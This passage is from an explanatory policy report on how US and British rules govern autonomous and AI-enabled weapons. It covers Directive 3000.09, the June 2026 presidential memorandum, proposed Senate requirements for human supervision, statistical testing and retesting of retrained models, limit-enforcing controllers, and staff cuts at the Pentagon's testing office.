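If Maven were classed as a weapon, it would probably count as semi-autonomous, because a person selects each target, and still avoid senior review. But it would have to meet the directive's standards for testing, training and interfaces. The most relevant would be the rule that data sources must be transparent to the people who use them and open to audit. Applied strictly, that rule could require the display to show how old a record is, which might have alerted reviewers to outdated information like that on the school in Minab.

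Britain's Ministry of Defence, by contrast, has a policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, that covers AI across the ministry and not just in weapons, so it would apply to both the self-driving truck and the targeting software. The ministry's 2022 AI policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in controlling weapons, which is about as vague as the American wording.

The British approach also has a gap, because a policy on AI may not cover conventional software that can fire by itself, as Patriot's did. The American directive applies to any autonomous weapon, whatever kind of software it uses. Governments at a UN conference agreed in November 2026 to start developing international rules, so countries may eventually settle on a common boundary.

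### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year. In mid-August, *DoW Issuances*, the official list from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), still gave the January 2023 version. No new text appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 rules seem to remain in force.

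The memorandum does not specify which clauses to change. It directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also to ensure that AI is reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action, which is close to what this report means by oversight. The Pentagon could cite the memorandum to support either a looser or a stricter directive.

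NOTUS reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking what considerations were going into the update. Gallego feared that the Pentagon would move too fast and that removing people from decisions would make it easier to go to war. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less concerned. He said the current text already adapts to new technology, and he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. But he thought Congress could usefully write human judgment into law.

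A yearly review of the policy has a clear advantage when AI changes within months. Republican senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy could be out of date six months after its adoption. But a retrofit that takes several years might face different rules at its first and second approvals, so the Pentagon will need to decide which version of the policy applies to a weapon already in development.

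### What the Senate committee would put into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed its own rules in the annual defence bill, which it finished drafting on 10 June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and includes substantial portions of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. According to NOTUS, the defence bill had yet to reach the Senate floor in June. It can bind the Pentagon only if both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

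The committee's text would write the existing senior review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by issuing a new directive. It is also more specific about what human judgment means. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if it fails. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

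These requirements cover much of what the directive leaves vague, though they don't specify how much time an operator should have to respond. Manual control could also be hard to provide when a retrofit has removed the old controls, as on the converted Black Hawk. The committee supports autonomous weapons in general and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

Its most useful proposal may be a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Many questions about existing systems, including how often the X-62A's safety trips disconnected the AI agents, remain open because nobody has published such figures. If only officials could read the record, the public would still lack this information, but programmes could learn from each other's mistakes.

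### Why the usual tests suit AI badly

Engineers test conventional software against written requirements. If a gun must not fire while a hatch is open, a programmer can find the lines of code that stop it from firing, and a tester can open the hatch and pull the trigger. When an update changes another part of the program, engineers can often show that it leaves those lines unchanged.

A trained model's ability to recognise a tank comes from a large set of numbers adjusted in training rather than from a line of code, and further training may change all of those numbers. An update that trains the gun's model to recognise a new drone could make it worse at telling a tank from a tractor, and an engineer cannot rule this out by reading the changes.

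Testers therefore have to measure how often the model makes mistakes. If it has a probability p of failing in each independent trial, the chance that it passes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough successful trials to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

In the earlier Patriot example, the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. To show that a new model makes this mistake less often, testers would need about 30,000 trials with no such mistakes. Even if the VENOM team's 1,000 simulator runs of a scenario all succeeded, they would show only that failures are rarer than about three in 1,000. Since the result applies to one version of the model, an army that retrained it every month and repeated the tests each time would need about 1,000 trials a day.

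Simulators can run that many trials, but the results are only as accurate as the simulation. The ACE team found differences between simulated and real flight even in a planned test. In war, an enemy will look for situations the testers left out, so trials based on ordinary conditions may underestimate the failure rate.

The Pentagon has begun to adapt its testing methods to AI. It issued a guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems in February 2025, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. NSPM-11 also calls for standard methods for testing AI for national security.

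### What to test again after an update

The directive requires further testing of changes made after a weapon's first operational tests, to ensure that they have not weakened critical safety features. Testers also look for new operating states, such as a new automatic mode. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, can require tests of each new or revised state. If an update changes how the system moves between states, the whole system may need operational testing again.

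Suppose the gun has four states: safe, tracking, waiting for approval and firing. If it could move from any state to any other, there would be 4 × 3 = 12 transitions. Adding an automatic mode as a fifth state raises the number to 5 × 4 = 20. Testing these transitions is a good way to find faults like the one that killed the F/A-18 pilot. In that case, a launcher fired because it moved from standby to ready while the battery was in automatic mode.

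Retraining can escape this method. The gun may have the same five states and 20 transitions before and after an update, but now fire at tractors. A sensible retest of learned software would therefore also include:

- a fixed set of old cases, including every mistake that engineers believe they have corrected;
- objects that resemble whatever the model has newly learned to recognise;
- exchanges of data with other equipment, such as IFF;
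- operators who are used to the previous version and may expect it to fail in the old ways.

Thorough retesting conflicts with speed, which the directive also requires. Testers must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms with new data. This matters if an enemy discovers how to fool the weapon, because it would stay vulnerable until the fix had been tested.

During the fighting with the Houthis in 2024, a warship captain postponed an AI-based update. The crew knew the old software, and an unfamiliar version might have surprised them during an attack. But if the update corrected a serious fault, waiting was dangerous too. A short record of what the update changed and which tests it had passed could have helped the captain decide. The Navy could also run a new version alongside the old one, without connecting it to any weapon, and let the crew compare their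 results before switching.

### Requirements for what a system must never do

Testing cannot cover every situation a trained model may meet. A June 2026 proposal from the US Naval Postgraduate School would therefore add requirements for what a system must never do and have a separate component enforce them. This resembles the limit monitor on the X-62A, but it could apply to a weapon's use as well as to an aircraft's movements.

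One requirement for the gun might be that it never fires outside an assigned sector. A small controller between the AI and the firing circuit would measure the direction of the barrel and block any shot outside the sector. Testers could check this controller with conventional methods, at every angle if necessary. Engineers could then retrain the AI without having to prove again that the gun fires only within the sector, provided the update could not alter the controller.

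This would reduce retesting, but only for limits that a simple component can measure reliably. Such a component can measure the angle of a barrel or detect whether a gunner has pressed a button. A rule that the gun must never fire at a civilian would require the component to recognise civilians, which is as difficult as the task that made the AI hard to test.

Absolute limits can also stop a weapon from firing when it is needed. If a drone attacks from just outside the sector, the controller will block the shot that could save the crew. An override would let the gunner fire, but every override adds a state to test and a chance of confusion. The limits therefore need to be few, and a commander should be able to see them before the mission.

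### Fewer people to check the tests

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff from 94 people to 46 and end its contractor support. Congress had created the office in 1983 to assess weapons independently of the services that buy them. In the order, he called some of its work redundant and not required by law, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

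The case for the cuts is that the services already run their own tests, and a second review can delay equipment that troops need. Hawley's complaint that most evaluation comes too late to change a design partly supports this. Money spent on earlier tests with real operators might achieve more than another report at the end.

Opponents of the cuts, including Reed, argued that so small a staff might not be able to oversee major programmes properly. A service that has promised a weapon by a certain date has a reason to interpret doubtful results favourably. DOT&E's reports on the Apache show what an independent office can contribute. They described false alarms and a poor connection to drones, while Army accounts of teaming were often favourable. The findings did not make the Army fix the problems promptly, but they gave Congress and the public something to compare with the official accounts.

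The cuts matter particularly for retrofits because Directive 3000.09 leaves DOT&E to decide when a new operating state needs more testing. If the office has too few people to follow frequent software updates, the requirement can remain in force but go unused. The Senate committee would add to the office's work by making it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons function as expected in realistic conditions.

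The office that promotes responsible use of AI is also short of staff. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that GAO found the office had filled only three of its 10 authorised positions by February 2026. The directive requires senior reviewers to check that an AI weapon is consistent with the Pentagon's responsible AI plan, but 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were still incomplete in April.
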